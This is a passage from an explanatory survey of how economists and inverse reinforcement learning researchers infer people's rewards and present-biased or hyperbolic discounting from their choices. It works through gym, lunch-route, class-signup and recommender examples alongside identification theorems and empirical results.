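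In 2020, Abbring and Daljord criticised the published version of the study in a comment. According to Abbring and colleagues, the comment showed that the study's main identification claim had no implications for the model and that its main proof was "incorrect and incomplete". But they think their own results may show that the model is formally identified, and they don't conclude that the estimates are wrong or that nobody could recover β and δ from such data.

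However, those results assume that people are sophisticated, while Fang and Wang's estimates describe women who are almost entirely naive. Abbring and colleagues say that their approach does not easily extend to naive people. They cite a proof for partly naive people by Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi, but it covers only three periods and a particular set of restrictions. So there is still no proof that the data could have identified the mammogram estimates.

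Some of the exclusion restrictions are also doubtful. Insurance can reduce what a woman pays for a mammogram today, so it probably affects the immediate cost as well as her future health. The method also assumes that women know how much a mammogram reduces their risk. A woman who underestimates the benefit will skip mammograms just as one who discounts it heavily will, so the estimates will overstate her impatience.

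The estimates may also be less precise than reported. Fang and Wang tested their method on simulated data with a true β of 0.6. With 12,500 observations, about as many as in the mammogram study, the estimates of β had a standard deviation of 0.16. For the mammogram study, they report a standard error for β below 0.09. The simulated problem was different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if the true standard error of β were 0.16, an estimate of 0.72 would be less than two standard errors from 1, and the evidence for present bias would be weak.

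### Several environments and planning horizons

If an observer can't find a good exclusion restriction, it may help to watch the same person in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and two co-authors that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

A second environment would help distinguish the two explanations in the gym example. Suppose the observer offers membership of a gym that has closed down. The naive gym-goer can't plan to exercise there, so buying is worth −1 to her and she refuses. The exponential discounter who gets a reward of +1 from owning a membership still buys. No exponential discounter with fixed rewards and no uncertainty would buy a membership of an open gym that she never used but refuse one of a closed gym, because she would know that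 she wouldn't exercise at either. Uncertainty makes the test less decisive, because a consistent person might pay for an open gym in case she feels like exercising.

The observer could offer the sophisticated gym-goer the contract that penalises leaving. She would sign it, while someone who didn't value fitness would refuse.

The drawback is that the observer must either run experiments or happen to see the environment change. The observer must also assume that the person understands the change and that her rewards and discounting stay the same.

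Observing people with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors, according to a 2024 paper by Yao and co-authors that Rawat and Rust cite. To see why this might work, suppose the student who works half the time has a classmate who finds working equally unpleasant but is leaving tomorrow, so she gets none of the future gain. Her log odds of working are then minus the cost, so if they are −5, the cost is 5 and the first student's βδ must be 0.5. This inference requires the two students to have the same reward function, but people with different planning horizons may well enjoy different things.

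These methods recover β only because they assume that rewards don't depend on the evaluation date. Without that assumption, a changing reward function could explain the same choices as present bias.

### Which predictions survive

Often an observer wants to know β and δ only to predict what people will do after some change. Rawat and Rust report in their August 2026 survey that some predictions are the same for every set of rewards and discount factors that fits the data.

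The student who works half the time illustrates both. The table shows the share of days on which she would work under each of the two explanations of her behaviour. In the first, she is time-consistent, with β = 1, δ = 0.9 and a cost of 9. In the second, she is present-biased, with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and a cost of 5.

| Change | Consistent student | Present-biased student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
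| An unexpected bonus of 1 for working today | 73% | 73% |
| The future gain rises from 10 to 13 | 94% | 82% |
| Present bias disappears | 50% | 99% |

The observer can safely predict the effect of the bonus, because it adds 1 to the log odds whatever the cost and discount factors are. To predict the effect of a larger future gain, they need to know βδ. To predict what would happen without present bias, they need to know β itself, which is the hardest to estimate. Fang and Wang's prediction that 82% of women would get mammograms if they had no present bias therefore depends on β.

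Rawat and Rust say that researchers often treat the discount factor as known. Researchers also usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Predictions from the resulting models depend on these assumptions, which are hard to verify, but researchers can sometimes check the predictions themselves. For example, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

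Such a check reveals more about discounting under some treatments than others. If an experimenter gave the student the one-day bonus and she worked 73% of the time, both explanations would fit her choices. If the experimenter instead raised the future gain to 13, at least one explanation would not fit.

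## How much can be learned about the reward once the discount function is known?

An observer can't work out the gym-goer's rewards even with unlimited records of her choices and exact knowledge of how she discounts and whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Skalse and Abate prove that if she is naive or sophisticated, at least one number for each state remains unknown. These numbers don't affect what she does, but they can change what the observer would advise her to do.

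### Noisy versions of the three agents

Skalse and Abate add random slips to all three types of agent, so that their choices reveal the strength of their preferences. The agent gives each action a value, multiplies it by a number that sets how rare slips are, and chooses the action with a probability proportional to e raised to the result. If the multiplier is 1, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their values, as they did for the student who worked half the time. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) call an exponential discounter who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

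The three types calculate the value of an action differently:

- A naive agent adds the reward for the action to the discounted value of the best plan that could follow it, as judged now.
- A sophisticated agent adds the reward to the discounted value of what it expects to do next.
- A resolute agent calculates like a naive one but counts every delay from the start, so the value of an action depends on the date.

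In the gym example, with weights of 1/(1+k), the naive and sophisticated agents both value exercising at −1 once they are at the gym, so they exercise on 27% of visits. The resolute agent values it at 2 and exercises on 88%. (The formula that Skalse and Abate print for the resolute agent gives the current reward full weight on every date. This must be a slip, because it would send the resolute gym-goer home.)

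The sophisticated agent foresees how its weights will change, but not its own mistakes. It values buying a membership at −1 because it expects to go home every time. If it took into account that it will exercise on 27% of visits, it would value buying at about −0.46.

### Ties and dates

When every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, each type of agent has at least one deterministic policy that fits its definition. But a sophisticated agent can have several such policies, under which the same action has different values.

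In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can stop at once for a reward of 0.5 or go on. If it goes on, it can take a reward of 1 at the next step or wait one more step for a reward of 2. When it reaches that choice, both options are worth 1 after discounting. At the start, though, the smaller reward is worth 0.5 and the larger about 0.67. Going on is therefore worth about 0.67 to an agent that expects to wait, but only 0.5 to one that expects to take the smaller reward. Both agents correctly predict what they will do, so both are sophisticated. To get a single value, Skalse and Abate assume that the agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, which makes going on worth about 0.58.

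The problem also arises outside small puzzles. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions a standard model of economic growth to which Krusell and Smith added quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria, so even someone who knew everything about the people in the model could not predict how much they would save.

No rule based on the state alone can describe a resolute agent, because its choice can also depend on when it reaches the state. Suppose it can have 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, the options are worth 2 and 3/2, so it takes the 2. If it arrives after two steps, it still uses its original weights, so the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4, and it waits for the 3. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Fedus and colleagues overlooked this in 2019 when they tried to train programs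 with hyperbolic discounting. A program that took account of the date learned faster and earned more reward.

### Potential shaping

People who train programs by reinforcement learning often add extra rewards as hints, and they don't want the hints to change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to do this for exponential discounters, called potential shaping. The trainer assigns any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and 0 to the end of the episode. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

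R(s, a, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose δ = 0.5 and only one state has a potential, which is 10. Entering that state then adds 5 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10. For an agent that gives the next step half as much weight as the present one, these two changes cancel out.

When every state has a potential, the potential subtracted at each step cancels the discounted potential added at the step before, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in that state, so the differences in value and the choice probabilities stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misunderstanding of this result. An agent moving in a loop can collect a positive extra reward at every step, but it gains nothing by doing so because the discounted total of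 the extra rewards is the same for every policy.

A trainer can rely on this invariance, but it limits what an observer can learn about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices determine its reward except for potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, the agent would make the same choices whether their rewards were 4 and 0 or 2 and 2.

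Econometricians face the same ambiguity, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar as well as to later work on IRL. When econometricians set the reward for one action in each situation to 0, they are choosing the potentials.

### A different reward and a different plan

The formula for potential shaping works because exponential weights multiply, so the weight at a delay of two is the square of the weight at a delay of one. An agent can therefore find the value of an action by adding its reward to δ times the value of the next state. An agent can't do this with hyperbolic weights, which are 1/2 at a delay of one and 1/3, rather than 1/4, at a delay of two. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) gives this as a reason standard methods are unstable when discounting is not exponential.

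Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by defining shaping through its effect. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state s, switching from one reward to the other changes the naive agent's values for all actions by the same amount Φ(s). They define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way, using the sophisticated agent's values. They prove in Theorem 5 that any reward can be shaped in this way with any choice of potentials. An observer can construct the shaped reward by working backwards from the last states.

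Theorem 6 states that a noisy sophisticated agent's choices determine its reward up to sophisticated potential shaping, and Theorem 7 states the same for naive agents and naive shaping. Both proofs use the fact that log odds depend only on differences between values. Two rewards therefore produce the same choices exactly when switching between them shifts all the values in each state by the same amount.

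The gym example shows how much about the reward can remain unknown even when the discount function is known. Suppose we lower the benefits of exercise by 36, from 30 to −6, and then look for other changes that would leave the gym-goer's behaviour unchanged.

| | True reward | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
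| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benefits | 30 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

At the gym, the benefits are one period away. Lowering them by 36 makes exercising worth 18 less to a naive or sophisticated person, so we raise the reward for exercising by 18, from −16 to 2, which brings the value of exercising back to −1.

Under the original rewards, the naive person plans at the start to exercise, which is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. Under the new rewards, that plan is worth 2/2 − 6/3 = −1, so she plans to go home instead, for 0. To make up for the lost 2, the reward for buying has to rise from −1 to 1. The sophisticated person expects to go home in both cases, so her reward for buying doesn't change.

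The naive person with the new reward buys a membership 73% of the time and exercises on 27% of visits, exactly as before. But she now likes buying memberships, mildly enjoys exercise and suffers for it later. When she buys a membership, she plans to go home without exercising. An observer who knew her discount function, her naivety and how often she slips still could not tell whether she was abandoning her plan or carrying it out by going home. We reject the second explanation because what we know about exercise makes it hard to believe, but her choices are no evidence against it.

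Skalse and Abate have no matching theorem for resolute agents. The last column of the table works because the gym-goer always gets to the gym one period after the start, when she counts effort at 1/2 and benefits at 1/3. If she sometimes started at the gym with a membership, she would then count effort at 1 and benefits at 1/2, and the reward for exercising would have to be 2. It can't be both 2 and 8, so the new reward would fail. We can therefore learn more about the reward from a resolute person's choices on different dates than from a naive person's.

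This advantage disappears if rewards can depend on the date. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ambiguity can then arise at every time step. It proposes, as one remedy, preferring rewards that change as seldom as possible. This would count against the explanation that a person enjoys exercise four times as much on some days as on others.

### Using the reward with other weights

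An observer who thinks a person's steep discounting is a mistake may want to learn her reward in order to advise her as if she discounted differently. Suppose she can sign up for a class or decline, and she gives rewards one step later a weight of 1/2. Signing up is a nuisance with a reward of −2, finishing the class one step later brings 6, and declining brings 0. The observer wants to know what she would do if she discounted exponentially with δ = 0.9.

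Now add 5 to the reward for entering the class and take 10 from the reward for leaving it.

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up | −2 | 3 |
| Finishing | 6 | −4 |
| Value of signing up with a weight of 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of signing up with a weight of 0.9 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

The person behaves the same under both rewards, signing up 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.9, however, the later loss of 10 counts as 9, and the extra 5 no longer makes up for it. The value of signing up falls by 4, and the observer's advice changes from signing up to declining. Because she signs up at the first step, the example works whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

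Skalse and Abate's Theorem 9 generalises the example. It covers every environment where episodes have bounded length and some action affects the chance of reaching a state other than the end. If two discount functions give the next step different weights, any reward can be replaced by another that leaves behaviour unchanged under the first discount function but changes it under the second. If the second is exponential, the replacement can also change the best policy. The theorem also applies when both discount functions are exponential, so the difficulty does not depend on hyperbolic discounting.

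Theorem 8 covers discount functions that differ only at longer delays. For example, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 agree about the next step but not about the one after. Suppose we add a reward of 5 for declining an offer, received now, and 10 for accepting it, received in two steps. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter values both additions at 5, while the exponential discounter values the delayed one at only 2.5. For this kind of difference, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem occurs in some environment, whereas Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments.

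Both theorems include resolute agents, but the proof of Theorem 9 doesn't always work for them. Suppose a resolute person can sometimes choose whether to enter a state at the start, and sometimes only one step later. Entering gives a reward of r, leaving one step after that gives q, and declining gives 0. If she weights a reward k steps from the start by 1/(1+k), entering is worth r + q/2 in the first case and r/2 + q/3 in the second. If her log odds of entering are 0.5 and 1, then r must be −4 and q must be 9. Because only this reward fits, an observer could safely advise her using any discount function.

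### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Theorems 8 and 9 prove that a misleading reward exists, but not that an algorithm will choose it. In the class example, every reward that fits assigns r to signing up and 2(1 − r) to finishing. An algorithm that minimised the sum of the squares of these two values would choose 0.8 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.9 on finishing, signing up would then be worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16, so the advice would be correct even though both values are wrong.

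With a weight of 0.9, signing up is worth 1.8 − 0.8r, which is negative only if r is above 2.25. The observer therefore only needs to know whether r, her enjoyment of the act of signing up, is above 2.25. If it isn't, the advice to sign up is right. The observer could ask her, or rely on what most people say about filling in forms.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a general method for such cases. They point out that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They would instead consider every reward that fits and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the observer knows that r is between −5 and 3, the observer should advise her to sign up, because her loss would then be at most 0.6, while she could lose 5.8 if advised to decline.

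Lazzati and Metelli's method also measures the remaining risk, which the theorems don't. If r could be anywhere between −50 and 50, even the better piece of advice could leave her almost 40 worse off, and the observer would need more information before giving any. Their model has no discounting, but the method can use any set of possible rewards, including the sets that Theorems 6 and 7 describe. The method is cautious by design, so it may give up a likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss.

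*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) averages the rewards that fit the choices. If every r between −5 and 3 is equally likely, the average reward is −1 for signing up and 4 for finishing, and signing up is worth 2.6. These results depend on the range and the probabilities, which the observer has to supply.

### One environment, short episodes and the right discount function

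The theorems concern a person in a single environment. Offering the sophisticated gym-goer the contract that penalises leaving would rule out the altered reward in the table. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments will work in new ones, even if the observer can't identify it completely, as long as actions lead to sufficiently different results across those environments.

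Skalse and Abate limit the length of episodes because hyperbolic weights fall too slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value. Sophistication can also be awkward without a fixed limit, even if an episode is certain to end eventually.

In one example, an agent can either start on a path that leads to a reward of 100 after 29 steps, worth 3.33 now, or take a treat worth 1 and, with 99% probability, face the same choice two steps later. If it expects to choose the treat every time, the treats are worth only about 3.0, so it should start on the path. If it expects to start on the path next time, one treat followed by the path is worth about 4.1, so it should take the treat. A sophisticated agent that follows the same rule on every visit therefore has to choose at random.

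The assumption that the observer knows the discount function is the hardest to satisfy, because choices reveal β and δ only imprecisely. Suppose a person gains 500 on entering a state and loses 1,000 one step later. If her weight on the next step is 0.5, these cancel. An observer who thinks the weight is 0.51 might infer a gain of 510 and a loss of 1,000, which also cancel at that weight. With her actual weight, however, the inferred rewards would make entering worth 10, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she is better off entering.

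*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a theorem to this effect for exponential discounters. If the assumed δ is wrong at all, the inferred reward can recommend the wrong policy in any environment where actions affect which state comes next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the chooser can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, and few everyday choices involve huge gains and losses that almost cancel. But Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, so an observer can't avoid the problem just by improving the model. Skalse and Abate leave the corresponding analysis for misspecified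 hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discount functions to future work.

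## How do learning algorithms handle time-inconsistent people?

An algorithm that assumes every cigarette or skipped workout reflects what a person values will make mistakes about the values of people who abandon their plans. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that allow for time inconsistency, which differ mainly in their assumptions. Some assume a form of discounting and infer the rewards, one assumes the rewards and infers the discounting, and others try to learn both.

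### Lunch with Alice and Beth

In an early attempt, Evans and colleagues wrote a program that jointly infers a person's rewards, beliefs, discounting and tendency to make mistakes. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

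Suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, the café is worth 2 on arrival and 5 a step later, and a reward k steps away is weighted by 1/(1+k). The first donut branch is three steps from the start. The café is seven steps away, and the shortest route to it passes the door of the second donut branch after four steps.

| Where the person is | Café by the shortest route | Nearest donut |
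|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2/8 + 5/9 = 0.81 | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 |
| At the door of the second branch | 2/4 + 5/5 = 1.50 | 6 − 4/2 = 4.00 |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café and ends up eating a donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a detour around the second donut branch if it adds only one step, which leaves the café worth 0.72 to her. If the detour adds two steps, the café is worth only 0.65, so she goes straight to the first branch.

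To value an action, Alice and Beth each have to predict their own later choices. Their code differs in one number, the delay each assigns to her future self when making that prediction. Alice assigns a delay of 4 to the self who will reach the second branch in four steps, so she expects to compare the donut and the café there with the same small weights she uses at the start. Beth assigns a delay of 0 to every future self, so she expects to give a donut its full weight once she is at the door. Both actually choose with a delay of 0 when they get there, so only Beth predicts her choice correctly.

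### Working backwards from the walk

The program starts with the street map, the hyperbolic formula and the rule that people choose better actions more often. It infers the rewards, the steepness c, how often the person chooses a worse action, which restaurants she believes are open, and whether she is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount. Evans and colleagues chose uniform priors, which make every value within a limited range equally likely at the start. The program calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination of values, then updates the priors by Bayes' rule.

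From Alice's walk, the program infers that she is either naive or very prone to slips. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut. With the numbers above, the café's later reward must then be between about 4 and 17.5. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may also have taken her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know that.

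In a harder case, the program is given data on three lunch trips by the same person, who eats donuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version that assumes she is time-consistent infers that she prefers donuts, and has to treat the café visit as a mistake.

A probability of 0.59 is a weak conclusion, since a program that treated the two restaurants alike would start at 0.5. The figure also depends on the prior for slips, and rises if Evans and colleagues assign a lower prior probability to very erratic people.

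Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error of 7 percentage points is only about one standard error for a sample of 50. A 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

Two other experiments show how much the judges relied on background knowledge. In one, 120 people saw the walker choose the café twice, then rated explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people saw one of the walks with no history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower in this case, because temptation explains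 the walk only if the rewards lie in a narrow range.

Agreement with human judges is limited evidence that the program is right, because the judges might make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard.

### Two systems instead of many selves

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, a 2019 conference paper, models a person as two systems that persist over time instead of a succession of selves. System 1 is fast and automatic, while system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function and exponential discount factor. The person maximises system 2's reward minus a cost of self-control, which is ψ times what system 1 loses by not getting its best option.

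Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. If ψ is 2.5 and the snack is immediate, the donut is worth −1 overall and the smoothie is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the person eats the donut. If she instead chooses a day ahead, with discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the donut is worth −0.99 and the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 2.5 × 0.6 = −0.51, so she orders the smoothie.

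Both snacks arrive on the same day and have no after-effects, so no single discount function with fixed rewards could produce this reversal. System 1's best option is the same whatever she chooses, so in effect she adds up two rewards, discounted at different rates, as in Armstrong's example of the party and the evening of study. Evans and colleagues would have to explain the reversal by giving the donut a bad after-effect that she discounts when the donut is close.

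The paper tests inference on simulated people in a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. The algorithms were given 50 noisy walks from every starting square and the true discount factors. An algorithm that modeled each person as a single consistent agent inferred that donuts were rewarding, because walkers who started near the donut ate it. An assistant relying on this inference would offer a donut to someone whose system 2 would rather have nothing. An algorithm with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 valued donuts.

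The result also depended on how the model calculated the cost of self-control. The naive version assumes that system 1 will determine every later choice, while the sophisticated version uses the choices the person will actually make. An algorithm built for the naive version drew the wrong conclusion about people who followed the sophisticated one. With the versions reversed, the algorithm still ranked the rewards correctly.

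### Inferring discounting from known rewards

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, reversed the usual problem by assuming that the reward function is known and inferring the discount function. Their data are the times when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions must have equal value at each switch, so the algorithm looks for discount parameters that make their values as close as possible.

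One approach uses a flexible hyperbola that weights a reward at delay k by (1 + k/b)^(−a), where a and b are unknown parameters. It describes someone who is unsure how likely the rewards are to stop. Her estimate of that risk per period is a/(b + t) after t periods, so it falls as the rewards continue.

Suppose, for simplicity, that she spends her income while this risk is above some threshold and invests it once the risk is lower. The interest rate puts the threshold at 0.2 in one task, where she switches after 5 periods, and at 0.1 in another, where she switches after 15. Then a/(b + 5) = 0.2 and a/(b + 15) = 0.1, so b = 5 and a = 2. An observer who misjudged her rewards and set both thresholds twice as high would get the same b but a = 4. The inferred weight on a reward five periods away would then be 1/16 instead of 1/4, so the mistake about her rewards would make her look much more impatient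 than she is.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, one about saving and one about moving towards a small nearby reward or a large distant one. When they added noise to the switching times, the best-fitting parameters were still close to the true ones. They did not test the method on people.

However, their method doesn't describe the gym-goer. They call the switch from spending to investing a preference reversal, but the simulated person planned it from the start. Like someone who doubts a promise, she keeps the same ranking of later rewards as time passes. To describe a naive hyperbolic discounter, the algorithm would have to restart the discount function at every step.

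### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased people can reveal more about their values than rational people do, provided the observer knows the bias.

The gym example shows why. Suppose an observer knows the price (−1) and the effort (−16), and wants to learn the benefits of exercise. If a consistent person who doesn't discount buys a membership and exercises, the observer learns only that the benefits are above 17. If a naive person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 buys a membership but then goes home instead of exercising, the observer also learns an upper limit. The benefits must be above 18, or she wouldn't have bought the membership, and below 32, or she would have stayed.

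Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of bias in small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the rewards were easier to infer at some strength of the bias than when the simulated person was perfectly rational.

They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their rewards. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The algorithm's error score, which is lower when it gives the true reward a higher probability, was 1.383 for the seven-step drivers, barely lower than the 1.386 it would have been without any data. For the three-step drivers it was 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four reward functions down to two.

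The benefit can disappear if the observer assumes the wrong kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues' algorithm treated biased people as rational people who sometimes make mistakes, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength.

The same is true of the naive gym-goer. An observer who thinks her β is 0.6 will infer benefits between about 17.7 and 26.7. If the true benefits are 30, this range is too low, but the observer still correctly concludes that exercise is worth the effort. An observer who assumes the gym-goer is consistent and doesn't discount will conclude that the benefits are below 16 and that she enjoys owning a membership.

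One of the eight biases is a form of hyperbolic discounting, but it doesn't make anyone change their mind. In Chan and colleagues' formula, each step of delay turns a value V into V/(1 + cV). This adds c to 1/V, so a single reward r delayed by k steps is worth 1/(1/r + ck), a hyperbola in k. Delaying two rewards equally adds the same amount to 1/V for both, so someone who prefers $100 to $110 a day later will have that preference however far off the pair is. The simulation therefore shows that short-sightedness can be informative, but it doesn't test inference from abandoned plans.

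### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They worried about cases like a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

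Their algorithms train a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then search for rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone can't determine both the planning and the rewards, so one algorithm first trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. A second uses no known rewards, but starts by assuming that people plan almost optimally.

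The table gives the results for simulated hyperbolic discounters on a grid. Each score is the reward someone would obtain by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a share of the best possible reward.

| Simulated person | Network, assuming optimal planning | Network, assuming random slips only | Network that learns from known rewards | Network that learns without known rewards | Exact calculation, assuming no bias |
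|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, with slips | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, with slips | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |

When the simulated people never slipped, an exact calculation that ignored their discounting beat every network. An algorithm could do well on this task just by finding the best square and going there. When people did slip, the network trained with known rewards did far better than the alternatives. With neither known rewards nor the initial assumption of near-optimal planning, the average score was only about 3%.

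These results suggest that an observer should first watch people in situations where their goals are obvious. But Shah and colleagues had to assume that people plan the same way in every task, and someone who gives in to donuts may be disciplined about deadlines.

### Recent work with people on simulated roads

Much of the newer work looks at limited foresight instead of estimating β. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people in a street-crossing simulation and 47 in a driving simulation. Their algorithm assumes that each person has one reward function but plans further ahead in some situations than in others. It trains several planners on that reward, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. A separate component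 learns which planners best match people's choices in each situation.

| Task | Standard IRL | Variable foresight | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the street | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Driving | 63% | 72% | 79% |

The percentages measure how often each method's most likely action matched what people did in new episodes. Allowing foresight to vary clearly improved on standard IRL, but a program that imitated people without inferring any rewards was more accurate than either.

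Standard IRL and the new method also inferred similar rewards. The average correlation between them was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, nearly as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Better predictions therefore don't show that the algorithm has found a more accurate reward, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

Kim and colleagues found some links between inferred foresight and people's questionnaire answers. For example, drivers who reported more impulsive behaviour changed their planning depth more when another car was close ahead. But this measure was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the algorithm, so it isn't yet a reliable way to describe individuals.

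Other methods let the person change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for algorithms that observe someone who is still learning to act well, though they also find settings where no guarantee is possible. They assume that the person's mistakes shrink over time, which isn't true of a naive gym-goer who buys a new membership every January and never uses it.

According to *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026), dynamic IRL allows rewards to vary over time. This could describe someone who likes exercise in spring and dislikes it in winter. But if the data contain her actions and not her plans, the algorithm can't tell whether she expected the change, so it can't tell whether her reward is dated or evaluator-dependent.

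### Recommender systems and language models

A recommender system that treats every click as a preference makes the same mistake as an algorithm that infers what people value from how many donuts they eat. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) separates an item's enrichment, its lasting value to the user, from its temptation, its immediate appeal. The distinction may explain why one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD but returned it unwatched four months later.

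They assume that choices and ratings are both weighted averages of enrichment and temptation, and that ratings put more weight on enrichment because people reflect before rating. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in choices and 0.8 in ratings. Suppose also that a documentary scores 10 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a reality show scores 4 for enrichment and 8 for temptation.

| | Choice score | Rating score |
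|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 |
| Reality show | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 |

The user watches the reality show but rates the documentary more highly. If an algorithm knows the weights, it can solve the two equations for each item's enrichment and temptation. But the scores stay the same if we swap the two labels and their weights, so the algorithm can identify which quantity is enrichment only by relying on the assumption about ratings. That assumption is plausible for films, but less so if people rate documentaries highly to seem serious.

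Anwar and colleagues also consider what the user would do instead of watching a recommended film. Recommending only the most enriching films may lead a tired user to choose something worse, while a student with an exam tomorrow may be best off with no tempting recommendations. Their system outperformed systems that ignored temptation, in simulations and on the MovieLens film ratings.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what users can do about an algorithm that maximises engagement. In the model, a deliberate system 2 decides whether to start an item and an impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue. For example, a user may want calm music while working but listen for longer when a favourite singer comes on. If she listens to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 20, she has to refuse the singer more than a third of the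 time before the algorithm gets more listening time by recommending calm music.

Refusing makes a user worse off immediately, so it is worthwhile only for users who care enough about later recommendations. In a simplified case, suppose that one refusal lowers a user's utility by 1 now and improves every later recommendation by 0.5. Refusing is worthwhile if 0.5δ/(1 − δ) is more than 1, so her discount factor δ must be above 2/3. If she could send the same signal by pressing a button that lowered her utility by 0.2, δ would only need to be above about 0.29. Shirali proves that such thresholds exist in the full model, where other users' behaviour matters too, and that a signal with a small utility loss can lower them substantially. The result is theoretical and assumes that users know how the algorithm will respond.

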